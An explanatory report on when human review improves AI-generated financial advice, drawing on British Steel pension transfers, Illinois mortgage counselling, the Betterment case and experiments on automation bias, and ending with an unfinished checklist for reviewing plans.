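The *Pension Schemes Act 2015* requires a pension scheme's trustees to check that a member has received "appropriate independent advice" before transferring the member's guaranteed benefits. The adviser must have regulatory permission to advise on such transfers. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't have this permission, so even a good recommendation from one doesn't meet the requirement.

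According to the Pensions Regulator's *DB to DC transfers and conversions* (2015), trustees check that the member has received advice, but they do not have to find out what the adviser recommended or whether the member is following it. The adviser gives the member a written confirmation to pass to the trustees. It names the member and her scheme, and states that she has received advice on this type of transfer from someone with the right permission. The trustees then look up the firm on the FCA's register. They should not ask for a copy of the advice.

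The law requires a member to consult an adviser before transferring but does not require the adviser's approval, so she can usually transfer even if the adviser tells her to stay. The adviser is therefore not a human in the loop in the strict sense. If the trustees forget to check that she took advice, they may have to pay a penalty, but the transfer is still valid.

The law requires advice on giving up a pension guarantee only if the pension is worth more than £30,000, so a 58-year-old woman with £28,000 in an old pension can give up its guarantee without seeing an adviser. Ordinary pots don't require advice at any size, so someone could move £300,000 between two of them on a chatbot's suggestion. The FCA's *CP25/39* (2025) proposed more support for people who make such transfers without advice, and new rules for digital pension planning tools.

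### British Steel

The advice rule had its hardest test in 2017, when Tata Steel UK could no longer afford to support the British Steel Pension Scheme. Members could join a new scheme with smaller future increases or stay in the old one, which was about to enter a national rescue fund that typically pays somewhat reduced pensions. About 44,000 members not yet drawing their pensions could instead transfer out.

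The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) reports that 7,834 members transferred out of the scheme, taking £2.8 billion with them. An average of 166 members a year had transferred in the previous ten years. The average transfer was worth £365,000. About 95% of those who left had advice from an authorised firm, so nearly all of them had the check the law intended.

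The FCA later reviewed 192 of the files and found that the advice was unsuitable in 47% and suitable in 21%. The other 32% did not contain enough information to judge. Across the wider market for these transfers, 17% of the advice was unsuitable. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) estimates that the advice was unsuitable in 46% of about 7,700 advised British Steel transfers, or for roughly 3,500 people.

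The advice probably helped some members. The FCA estimates that 79% of those who received advice transferred, which implies that about 2,000 people took advice and stayed. Some of them may have already planned to stay.

Most of the advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, an adviser would receive £7,300 for the average transfer and nothing for advising the same client to stay, although both recommendations take the same work. An honest adviser could still recommend staying, but a firm that did so often would struggle to cover its costs.

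The share of unsuitable advice was nearly three times as high in British Steel files as elsewhere in the market, where advisers could charge in the same way, so pay was not the only problem. Members had only a few months to decide, many distrusted their employer, and local firms suddenly had far more clients than usual. The National Audit Office reports that some firms saved time with a standard formula, collected too little information, or gave too much weight to a client's wish to leave. One steelworker with a £600,000 pension signed the transfer agreement after two 20-minute meetings in which the adviser did not ask about his finances, family or retirement plans.

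The rule also made other organisations less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, the steelworkers' union and the scheme's administrators told the National Audit Office they had expected compulsory advice to protect members. In December 2017 the trustees wrote to about 12,000 members to urge caution, remind them of the advice requirement and warn them about investment scams, but did not mention that the advice might be unsuitable.

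### Redress and the ban on paying only for transfers

At first, steelworkers had to complain individually. By early 2022, only a quarter of those advised to transfer had complained. Some did not know that their advice had been unsuitable, and others felt awkward about complaining to an adviser they knew. The FCA's *PS22/14* (2022) therefore set up a scheme requiring firms to review their past advice and compensate clients who had lost money.

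By 2024, at least 1,870 former members had received offers totalling more than £100 million, or roughly £53,000 each. Another 1,744 had received unsuitable advice but were owed nothing. Annuities, which provide a guaranteed income, had become cheaper, so the official calculation showed that these members' pots were now large enough to replace the pensions they had given up. Under the cost test from the previous section, their advice contained a material error but caused no financial harm. They avoided a loss by luck, because the adviser could not have known what annuities would cost years later.

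Some people who did lose money could not recover all of it. Many of the firms had failed, and the industry's compensation fund pays at most £50,000 or £85,000 per claim, depending on when the firm failed. In 670 claims the fund had resolved by 2022, the average loss was £82,600. The National Audit Office put the total shortfall at £18 million. By 2024, the FCA had banned 15 people and required £8.87 million in fines and contributions to compensation, although some of these penalties were under appeal. Several investigators, including the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints about the FCA, found that the FCA had not acted robustly or quickly enough.

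In October 2020 the FCA banned advisers from charging only when a transfer goes ahead, with limited exceptions. The table uses the National Audit Office's figures for the whole UK market, and the last row covers the first year of the ban.

| Year to September | People who received transfer advice | Share advised to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34,646 | 64% |
| 2017 | 86,554 | 72% |
| 2018 | 102,392 | 69% |
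| 2019 | 56,113 | 57% |
| 2020 | 53,475 | 58% |
| 2021 | 32,134 | 63% |

The number of people taking advice fell by 40% in the first year of the ban, but the share advised to transfer went up. That share may have risen because people who must pay even if they are advised to stay seek advice only when they have a good reason to leave. The figures also don't measure how much of the advice was suitable, so the rise doesn't show that the ban failed.

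Advice also became harder to find. The number of firms offering it fell from 2,987 in January 2017 to 1,160 in January 2022, after insurers raised their prices or refused to cover this kind of work. A rule that requires advice depends on enough firms being willing to give it.

### The Illinois mortgage mandate

Illinois tried a different compulsory check, in which the reviewer gained nothing from the sale. From September 2006, people in ten postal areas of Chicago who applied to state-licensed lenders had to take certain loan offers to a housing counsellor. The requirement depended on the type of loan and the applicant's FICO score, a US credit rating.

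| FICO score | Loans that needed a review |
|---|---|
| 620 or below | All |
| 621 to 650 | Interest-only loans, loans whose rate could change within three years, loans without full proof of income, repeat refinancing within a year, and all the loans in the row below |
| Above 650 | Loans whose balance could grow, loans with a penalty for early repayment, and loans with closing costs above 5% |

The lender had to pay the $300 fee whatever the counsellor said. In a session of one to two hours, the counsellor checked the borrower's income and spending, explained the offer and warned about common traps. The counsellor also entered the findings in a state database. The borrower could ignore the advice, but nobody could officially record the mortgage without a certificate showing that the borrower had attended or was exempt.

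About 1,200 borrowers had reviews before the state suspended the pilot in January 2007, after 20 weeks. Counsellors told about half of them that they could not afford the loan or could barely afford it. They found signs of fraud in 9% of cases, and in 22% the interest rate was more than three percentage points above the market rate. Most borrowers with adjustable-rate loans did not understand that their payments could change.

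*Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) compared the pilot area with 12 similar postal areas in Chicago, before and during the mandate. New loans from state-licensed lenders fell by 61%, and nearly half of these lenders left the area, more than twice the rate in the comparison areas. Among the borrowers and lenders the mandate targeted, the share of loans that defaulted within 18 months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from a typical rate of 27%.

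All of the measurable improvement came from the change in which lenders were active. Many lenders that specialised in risky loans had left. According to a summary of another version of the study, on the website of Agarwal (2024), some of the improvement also came from counselled borrowers who renegotiated their loans, but less than came from lenders. Counselling may therefore have helped a little.

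The prospect of a review changed more borrowers' decisions than the review itself did. *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) examined borrowers' choices at the lenders that stayed. Borrowers with credit scores of 620 or below, who had to see a counsellor whichever loan they chose, kept choosing risky types of loan about as often as before. Those with scores of 621 to 650 could often avoid the session by picking a safer loan, and they became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to choose the types that triggered a review for them.

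The counsellors do seem to have recognised bad loans. In a sample of 121 loans from one agency, those that borrowers took despite a counsellor flagging them as predatory were 6.5 percentage points more likely than the others to fall behind on payments within 18 months. For loans with signs of fraud, the difference was 12.3 points. The sample is small, but it suggests that the counsellors had more trouble changing what borrowers did than spotting bad loans.

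The counsellors' findings may not have led to much official action either. In their report, on the website of the US housing organisation NLIHC (2007), the counselling agencies said they knew of no state investigation into any of the suspected frauds.

It is hard to say whether the pilot left households better off, because some of the lost loans would have ended in default and others would have helped someone buy a home. Lenders also had reasons to leave unrelated to the counsellors. They could lose the right to repossess a property over a clerical error, and they could easily lend elsewhere because the pilot covered only ten postal areas. Community groups and mortgage brokers campaigned against the pilot.

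If a law required human review of every AI-generated financial plan, some AI companies might withdraw their planning services. Others might redesign their products to fall outside the rule. That would be good if they stopped recommending the riskiest transactions, but bad if they only relabeled those recommendations as "information".

### What robo-advisers have instead of a reviewer

A robo-adviser can do without individual review partly because the firm can test its fixed rules in advance. A questionnaire with six questions and four possible answers to each has 4,096 combinations of answers, and the firm can run every one through its software to look for portfolios that make no sense. No firm could test every possible input to a chatbot that lets clients describe their lives in their own words.

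The narrow range of products also limits the damage. A robo-adviser that offers only diversified funds can put too much of a client's savings in shares, but it cannot put all of them in one company or transfer the client out of a guaranteed pension.

The firm that runs the service is also responsible for it. A regional director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, said in a press release quoted by the news site CFO Dive that robo-advisers have the same obligations as all investment advisers to be open about their services and about changes or problems that could hurt clients.

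These protections depend on the firm checking its software, and Betterment, one of the first US robo-advisers, did not always do so. It offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value and buying similar ones, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. Betterment told clients it scanned their accounts for such losses every day, but from January 2016 to April 2019 it scanned only every other day.

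Financial Planning, a trade magazine, reports that this cost 25,000 accounts $1.9 million in tax benefits, or about $76 each. Two coding errors cost roughly 700 accounts another $1 million, or about $1,400 each. Financial Advisor, another trade magazine, reports that one of the errors began in April 2016, when two client databases stopped working together properly. This switched off tax-loss harvesting for at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on. Betterment did not discover the initial error until January 2019.

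According to the SEC, Betterment also failed to tell some clients about a limit on the service when they combined its portfolio with one from another company. The problems affected more than 25,000 accounts, which lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or about $160 per account. In 2023, Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty and distribute money to the affected clients. The SEC also found that Betterment's compliance procedures were inadequate, as the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023) explains.

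Reviewing portfolios one at a time would have been a poor way to find these faults. A planner looking at one client's portfolio would see sensible funds and have no reason to count how often the software scanned them. Even a $100 review would have cost more than the $76 a typical client lost from the missed scans. Comparing the accounts that had the service turned on with the accounts the software scanned each day could have caught both the missed days and the disabled accounts, at almost no cost per client.

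The case is weak evidence of how robo-adviser clients do overall. Someone who lost $160 in tax benefits may still have gained far more by moving idle cash into a diversified portfolio. Raw returns wouldn't be enough to judge by either, because people who choose a robo-adviser may be richer or more patient than those who don't, and a portfolio with more shares will look better after a good decade for shares. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to follow similar households with and without the service, count fees and tax, and check whether clients kept their investments through a crash.

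### How to pay and instruct a reviewer

A reviewer's fee should be the same whether or not the client goes ahead. The Illinois counsellors were paid this way, and they often told borrowers that a loan was unaffordable. The comparison with the British Steel pension advisers is imperfect, because the two groups dealt with different products and clients. But the steel advisers' incentive was strong enough that it would be a bad idea for an AI company to pay reviewers only for plans that clients carry out, which would create the same conflict. A fee for each review is safer, although a reviewer who depends on one company for most of her work may still avoid rejecting too many of its plans.

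Reviewers should not be the only judges of their own past work. When firms reviewed their British Steel advice for the redress scheme, they rated 49% of it unsuitable, close to the FCA's estimate, so most seem to have been reasonably honest under close supervision. Even so, the independent ombudsman upheld 55% of the complaints it resolved during the scheme. Clients with strong cases were probably more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean firms got more than half of their reviews wrong.

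A reviewer also needs enough information and freedom to reach a useful answer. The trustees in the British Steel case could confirm that advice existed but not whether it was good. A law that required only a reviewer's signature on AI plans would have the same weakness. The reviewer of a pension transfer has to see the client's income, debts and plans, and must be free to recommend leaving the pension where it is.

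Giving reviewers a veto as well would probably have blocked many loans in Illinois that borrowers could repay, because the flagged loans were only 6.5 percentage points more likely to fall behind than the others. But many people there ignored sound warnings. A reasonable compromise, though neither case tested it, is to let the client overrule the reviewer after reading a short statement of how much she could lose, in pounds.

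A sudden rush of clients can also overwhelm reviewers. The steel advisers faced one before a deadline, and AI could cause others if millions of people asked chatbots about their pensions in the week of a market crash. Compulsory reviews would then be least thorough when clients were most likely to make a costly mistake.

### When individual review is unnecessary

A person doesn't need to review each client's plan when the firm can test its automated rules on nearly every kind of case, mistakes cost each client little or are easy to undo, and someone monitors the results and compensates clients for errors. Choosing among a few diversified funds usually meets these conditions, but giving up a defined benefit pension does not.

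An AI-generated financial plan usually contains both kinds of decision. Most steps are routine, so sending the whole plan to an expert would be wasteful, but automating all of it would be reckless when one step is dangerous. A better design might let the AI collect the client's facts, use tested rules to choose her funds, and stop before any step that gives up a guarantee. The £30,000 threshold would be a poor way to decide when to stop, because a guarantee worth £28,000 can matter more to someone with small savings than one worth £40,000 does to someone rich.

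## Whether a human reviewer improves the advice

The cost test used invented rates for how often the reviewer caught errors (60%) and spoiled sound plans (5%). Experiments give some idea of the real rates and suggest that a reviewer also changes how often clients act on the advice.

### Bankers with the final say over an AI

In 2021 a large German savings bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, which pay well unless the borrower defaults. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used this plan to test human review of AI advice. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. The network was right about 73% of the time on loans it had not seen.

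Each of 27 experienced bankers then judged ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. The banker saw the same seven facts, rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and answered again. The researchers picked two of each banker's answers at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

Seeing the rating moved bankers closer to the AI, but they kept a good deal of their own judgement. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

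A loan either defaults or it doesn't, so when a banker and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The bankers disagreed with the AI on 30 of every 100 recommendations and scored 3 points lower overall, so for every 100 recommendations they must have corrected roughly 13.5 mistakes and added roughly 16.5.

If the AI was right on 70% of these loans, as it was on the ten that customers later saw, the bankers corrected about 45% of its errors and changed about 24% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones. When the cost test uses those rates, the £800 review leaves the client only about £140 better off on average, rather than £1,420.

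That is probably too pessimistic for a household plan. Loan defaults depend partly on luck, so a banker with excellent judgement will sometimes overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who checks whether an old pension has a guarantee can find the answer in a document, and so should spoil far fewer sound plans.

The experiment also does not rule out that the bankers did damage. With only 27 bankers, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse than the AI to 2 points better. The AI was a loan-default model, not a chatbot, so it could not misunderstand a client, quote an old tax rate or leave out an option. The bankers advised a typical customer, so nobody had to judge whether a loan suited a particular person.

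### Why customers followed advice from a banker

That autumn, Yang and colleagues tested the advice on customers visiting two of the bank's branches and included 130 of them in the analysis. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They decided once on their own and again after seeing advice. At least one customer in ten would receive the real outcome of one decision, chosen at random.

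The researchers randomly told customers that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, but the last group wasn't told about the AI. Everyone in a group saw the same advice, which in the two banker groups was what most of the bankers had recommended.

On four of the ten loans, the AI alone gave the same advice as the banker working with the AI, which allows a fair comparison between the 87 customers who received advice from one or the other. Their final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21.3 points for riskier loans, and the researchers could not detect a gap for safer loans.

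Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about a banker and AI. This suggests that customers did not follow the pair just because they thought two advisers would be more accurate than one.

In 2024 the researchers ran an online experiment with a final sample of 87 participants. All of them received identical advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. Their decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with a banker and 65% without one, an adjusted difference of 7.1 percentage points. Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how accurate each source would be. They expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time, and their guesses did not explain who followed the advice.

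Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser, explained more. People with more of it followed the advice more often, and a banker's involvement raised it mainly among people who had been unsure of their own decisions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker reassured people without convincing them that the advice was better.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the gap only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Participants also answered the trust questions after making their decisions, and people who have just followed advice may want to feel comfortable with that choice.

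In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, an AI persuaded people more than human advisers did. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). Their chatbot could present arguments in a conversation, while the bank's customers saw only a rating and a recommendation. Most of the human advisers in the experiment were also laypeople, who may be less reassuring than a banker.

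### When reassurance does harm

The extra trust helped the bank's customers. Both sources of advice were right on seven of the ten loans, and Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by about 45%. They measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, where a few near-total losses count heavily, so the evidence that payoffs rose is stronger than the evidence for the 45% figure.

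A professional's review could reassure a client about a bad plan as much as a good one. If the reviewer misses an error, the client may therefore be more likely to carry out the flawed plan.

Yang and colleagues did not calculate how good a reviewer must be to make up for this, but their figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose 1,000 clients receive flawed plans. Without a reviewer, 683 of them go ahead. With a reviewer who catches nothing, 792 do. If she catches and corrects a share d of the errors, the number falls to (1 − d) × 792. Review therefore reduces the expected loss only when

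(1 − d) × 0.792 < 0.683, which means d > 1 − 0.683 ÷ 0.792, or about 14%

Having a reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors than this is worse than having no reviewer. With the smaller gap from the online experiment, the threshold is about 8%. The bankers' implied catch rate of 45% is well above both thresholds.

The calculation uses agreement with the advice as a loose proxy for acting on it. A customer who had already decided to refuse a loan before reading advice to refuse it counts as agreeing. Someone who agrees with a pension plan might not send the forms.

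Reassurance also leads more clients to carry out sound plans. If acting on a plan is worth £5,000 more on average than doing nothing, an 11-percentage-point increase in the share of clients who act is worth about £550 per client. Unfortunately, this benefit doesn't depend on the reviewer improving the plan, so a firm could get the same effect by paying someone to sign plans without reading them. For someone who has left her savings in cash for ten years, reassurance could be the main benefit of seeing an adviser.

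### How professionals' portfolios compare with AI's

A reviewer who changes a plan helps only if her version is better. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study that compared the recommendations of 190 professional advisers with those of nine AI models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients.

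Most of the AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern.

The table shows what £100,000 would become after 20 years. The first three figures come from the study, and the last applies the same growth to what remains after a single £800 fee.

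| Portfolio and fee | Estimated value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Average human recommendation, no fee | £230,700 |
| Average human recommendation, 1% annual fee | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI configuration, no fee | £189,100 |
| Average human recommendation, one £800 fee | About £228,900 |

A typical 1% annual fee cancels almost all of the advisers' advantage over the most cautious AI, and if the fee is above 1.03%, the client does better with the AI. A client who mainly needs someone to correct an overcautious portfolio would pay far less with a one-time fee than with an annual one. An annual fee may also buy tax planning and reassurance during a crash, which these figures don't include.

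The study measures how far the AI models differed from the advisers, but it doesn't show who was right. In *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier version of the study that tested only ChatGPT and Gemini, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) explain why they treat caution as costly. Choosing a portfolio one step safer lowered the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year but lowered volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. This is a good argument for a client who can wait 20 years, but it is much less relevant to the 58-year-old woman, who needs cash in five years and could be hurt by a crash in the fourth.

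The advisers were also unusual. They worked in private banking in Western Europe, and more than a third of their real clients had over $30 million. They answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, long before the AI models did, so changes in investment opinion might explain part of the gap.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour having an AI write a first draft that a professional can override. Their experiment did not test this arrangement, because the advisers never saw the AI's recommendations.

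### Advisers' conflicts, beliefs and preferences

When an adviser overrides an AI, she may replace its bias with her own. The 190 advisers held about 41% of their personal portfolios in shares, while their real clients held 28%. Advisers who owned more shares also tended to have clients who owned more. Clients may choose like-minded advisers, but that cannot explain why advisers who took more risk with their own money were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients, whom every adviser saw.

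Baeckström and Matkovskyy call this projection, and found it was weaker among more experienced advisers. Gemini also showed strong projection when its prompt included an adviser's personal details and portfolio, but almost none without them. ChatGPT showed essentially none in either case.

Projection occurs even when advisers have nothing to sell. In 2015, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked 424 independent German advisers and 450 laypeople how much fictional investors should put in risky assets for retirement (*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, 2024). Nobody's pay depended on their recommendations. Both groups sensibly suggested less risk for investors who were older, more cautious or deeper in debt, and the advisers adjusted more for age and risk tolerance than the laypeople.

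People who took more risk in their own portfolios recommended more risk to others, and professionals' own income also influenced their recommendations. Only about 4% of the 10,000 advisers the researchers contacted completed the survey, so those who answered may not be typical.

Rumpf and colleagues review research on real advice, which is less favourable to human advisers. Mullainathan and colleagues sent mystery shoppers to advisers, who went along with mistakes such as chasing recent returns and steered even shoppers with cheap, passive portfolios towards expensive, actively managed funds. In Canadian data, Foerster and colleagues found that the adviser's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation in clients' portfolios as all the clients' characteristics combined.

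Conflicts of interest only partly explain why advisers give bad advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers chased returns and bought high-cost funds in their personal accounts too, even after leaving the industry. Many therefore seem to believe in their own bad advice. A flat fee would remove the kind of conflict the British Steel advisers had, but it wouldn't change the mind of an adviser who sincerely prefers expensive funds. If an AI recommends a cheap diversified fund, as GPT-5.2 usually did in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, a reviewer with these beliefs would make the plan worse.

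Reviewers may also have less information than the AI had. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which people consistently rated human advisers as more competent. But the researchers warn that people may hide an embarrassing mistake from a knowledgeable person for fear of being judged. A client might not mention to a planner a gambling debt she had told a chatbot about.

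Some advisers may also put less effort into checking an AI's plan than into writing their own. A study covered in InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026) suggests that advisers can react badly when clients also consult an AI, which may make the advisers less engaged. If so, a client might get a better review by describing her situation before showing the adviser the AI's plan.

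### How people miss an AI's mistakes

Even an unbiased reviewer can trust the AI too much. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this automation bias in 2,784 US residents recruited online. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure attributed to an AI was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

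Each participant was scored on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. A participant who accepted every table would have scored 43%. Participants averaged 66% to 68%, so checking helped, but how much depended on the type of error.

| Error in the figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
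| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Participants had read the rules in a tutorial, and a summary stayed at the bottom of every screen. In a household plan, a client would probably notice that her £190,000 had become £109,000 but might miss a misapplied tax rule. The participants were not experts in emissions, so the 31% is a better guide to review by clients than to review by qualified people. The figure is also a good reason to pay for a qualified reviewer, who should know the rules a client would overlook.

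Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. In a financial plan, these two effects might not cancel out, since overlooking the loss of a guarantee can cost far more than questioning a sound fund choice.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. That is too little to show how a professional would behave with a licence at stake, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, task and interface. Among participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier, those sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, but they also rejected more correct figures.

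Professionals seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested experts on suitable tasks. Three other studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias than studies of online workers did.

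A weaker effect can still do harm, as an experiment with medical experts shows. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, but in 38 they abandoned a correct answer. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

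Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the cost test, telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore raise d, the share of errors caught, but also f, the share of sound plans spoiled.

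### Whether people and AI do better together

Similar questions arise in medicine, programming and many other fields. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of those without it.

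A smaller group of 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In these, the human and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

In this second result, the better performer was sometimes the human, so it doesn't prove that human reviewers make AI worse. Suppose an AI's plan scores 50 out of 100, a planner's own plan would score 80, and the planner's review raises the AI's plan to 70. The pair has done worse than the planner alone, but the client is much better off than with the unreviewed plan. If the planner would have charged £3,000 to start from scratch and charges £800 for the review, the client may be happy with the reviewed plan.

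Whether adding a human improves the result depends heavily on who is better at the task. An earlier analysis by the same researchers covered 106 experiments, mostly with older forms of AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it found that the combination beat both the human and the AI when the human was stronger, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that analysis in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

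A good reviewer would therefore concentrate on what she does better than the AI. That may include finding out what the client wants, which the human expert did better than the AI in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment. She is probably not better at redoing a calculation by hand. The 2026 results also support this approach, because people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish cause and effect.

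These averages are a weak guide to any one kind of work, because results varied widely between experiments, which covered creative tasks as well as decisions. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the most unusual experiments, the gap between people and AI working together and the better of the two working alone shrank from 0.35 to 0.20.

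### Professionals checking AI's financial work

No published experiment appears to have had accountants, tax professionals or financial advisers check complete AI-generated household financial plans. The closest studies involve other tasks or other reviewers.

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four AI systems to score the 35 stocks in the main Spanish index each month for ten months. In one version, a person reviewed the answers and had the AI fix arithmetic mistakes, outdated data and misread financial ratios. The researchers conclude that AI can beat the market with enough guidance and substantial human oversight. They supplied the oversight themselves, so the results do not show how well an ordinary adviser would do it. Ten months is also a short time to judge stock picks, and a household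 plan involves much more than choosing stocks.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closer to the right method. It planted single wrong figures in AI-written financial briefs, such as a number from an earlier quarter, and counted how many lines the reviewer looked up. But the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. Swider studied people in *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, but examined how far taxpayers rely on accountants and on AI, not whether accountants catch an AI's mistakes.

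*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants working with AI. It warns that compulsory checks can become a formality and can also make a reviewer more attached to a mistaken first view.

A 2026 US Tax Court case, Clinco, shows that a qualified person can miss an obvious error. Thomson Reuters' *Tax practitioner warns of AI accuracy, privacy risks* reports that an attorney filed a brief citing court decisions that do not exist, and that the judge suspected AI had invented them. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* quotes the judge's warning that invented citations can make a taxpayer's case collapse.

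Looking up a court decision takes a few minutes, and the attorney had strong professional reasons to do it. One case cannot show how often such errors get through, because when a lawyer finds a false citation and deletes it, nobody else hears about it.

Researchers could measure the missing rates fairly directly. They might take 200 household plans and plant one error in half of them, such as an overlooked guarantee, an old tax rate or too much money in shares. Financial planners would then review the plans at their normal pace and fee, without knowing which had errors. The share of planted errors they corrected would give d, and the share of sound plans they made worse would give f.

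## How to check a plan before it is carried out

The nine steps below draw on professional guidance, ordinary good practice, and methods that researchers have tested separately. Nobody appears to have tested the steps together. They suit plans with at least one action that is hard to reverse.

### A retiree's plan to sell a fund

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) presents a test case for AI agents, built from real Indian fund prices and tax rules. An investor put Rs. 500,000 into a share fund in June 2023, and by 30 September 2026 the holding was worth Rs. 766,118. Earlier in the same tax year, he had made a Rs. 60,000 gain on listed shares.

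The rest of the example is invented. The investor is retired and needs Rs. 745,000 in December for a new roof. His pension covers his normal spending. He has Rs. 800,000 in bank deposits and never wants them to fall below Rs. 300,000. A chatbot recommends selling the whole fund holding, setting aside Rs. 18,345 for tax and paying for the roof out of the remaining Rs. 747,773.

| Step | Error it can catch | What the reviewer needs | Who or what can do it |
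|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the facts | A missing, wrong or made-up fact | Account statements, the last tax return, the client's prompts | Software reads the documents, and the client says what they leave out |
| 2. Record an independent view | An option or condition the AI left out | The confirmed facts, the AI's answer hidden, enough time | The reviewer's judgement |
| 3. Check each rule | An outdated or foreign rule | The official source and the date it took effect | Software finds the rule, and the reviewer decides whether it applies |
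| 4. Recompute the decisive figures | Bad arithmetic, double counting | Account data and the AI's assumptions | Software |
| 5. Test a bad scenario | More risk than the client can afford | Savings, debts, spending, the date the client needs cash | Software runs the numbers, and the client says what loss is bearable |
| 6. Compare simpler options | A needless or costly transaction | The cost and tax of each option | Software and judgement |
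| 7. Approve, change or reject | A known flaw that nobody acts on | The authority to stop the plan | Judgement, then the client's consent |
| 8. Record the reasons | The same mistake in later plans | The figures and sources from the earlier steps | The reviewer, with software filling in the figures |
| 9. Check the transaction | The wrong product, amount or account | The provider's confirmation | Software |

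### Confirming the facts and forming a view

The client's broker statement shows the Rs. 60,000 gain, but his prompts don't mention it. The reviewer should also ask him, "Have you sold any other investments since 1 April?", because software that reads the statements he uploads can't find an account he has forgotten.

Even when the AI has the right fact, it may not use it. In another of Yadav and colleagues' cases, the investor lived abroad, so the fund had to withhold tax before paying him. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up his status in all 15 runs of one test but gave the figure for an Indian resident in 14 of them. The researchers chose this model because it had failed in earlier trials. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered both cases correctly in all 20 of their final runs. A reviewer can quickly check for this problem by changing the fact and seeing whether the AI's answer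 changes.

The reviewer then writes down her own view before opening the chatbot's recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* describes a procedure in which accountants record their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100%, while the screen hides the AI's answer. The reviewer might write, "Sell the fund, expect tax of about Rs. 26,000, 80% confident." When she opens the plan and sees Rs. 18,345, she has a difference of about Rs. 7,700 to explain.

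### Checking the rules and the tax

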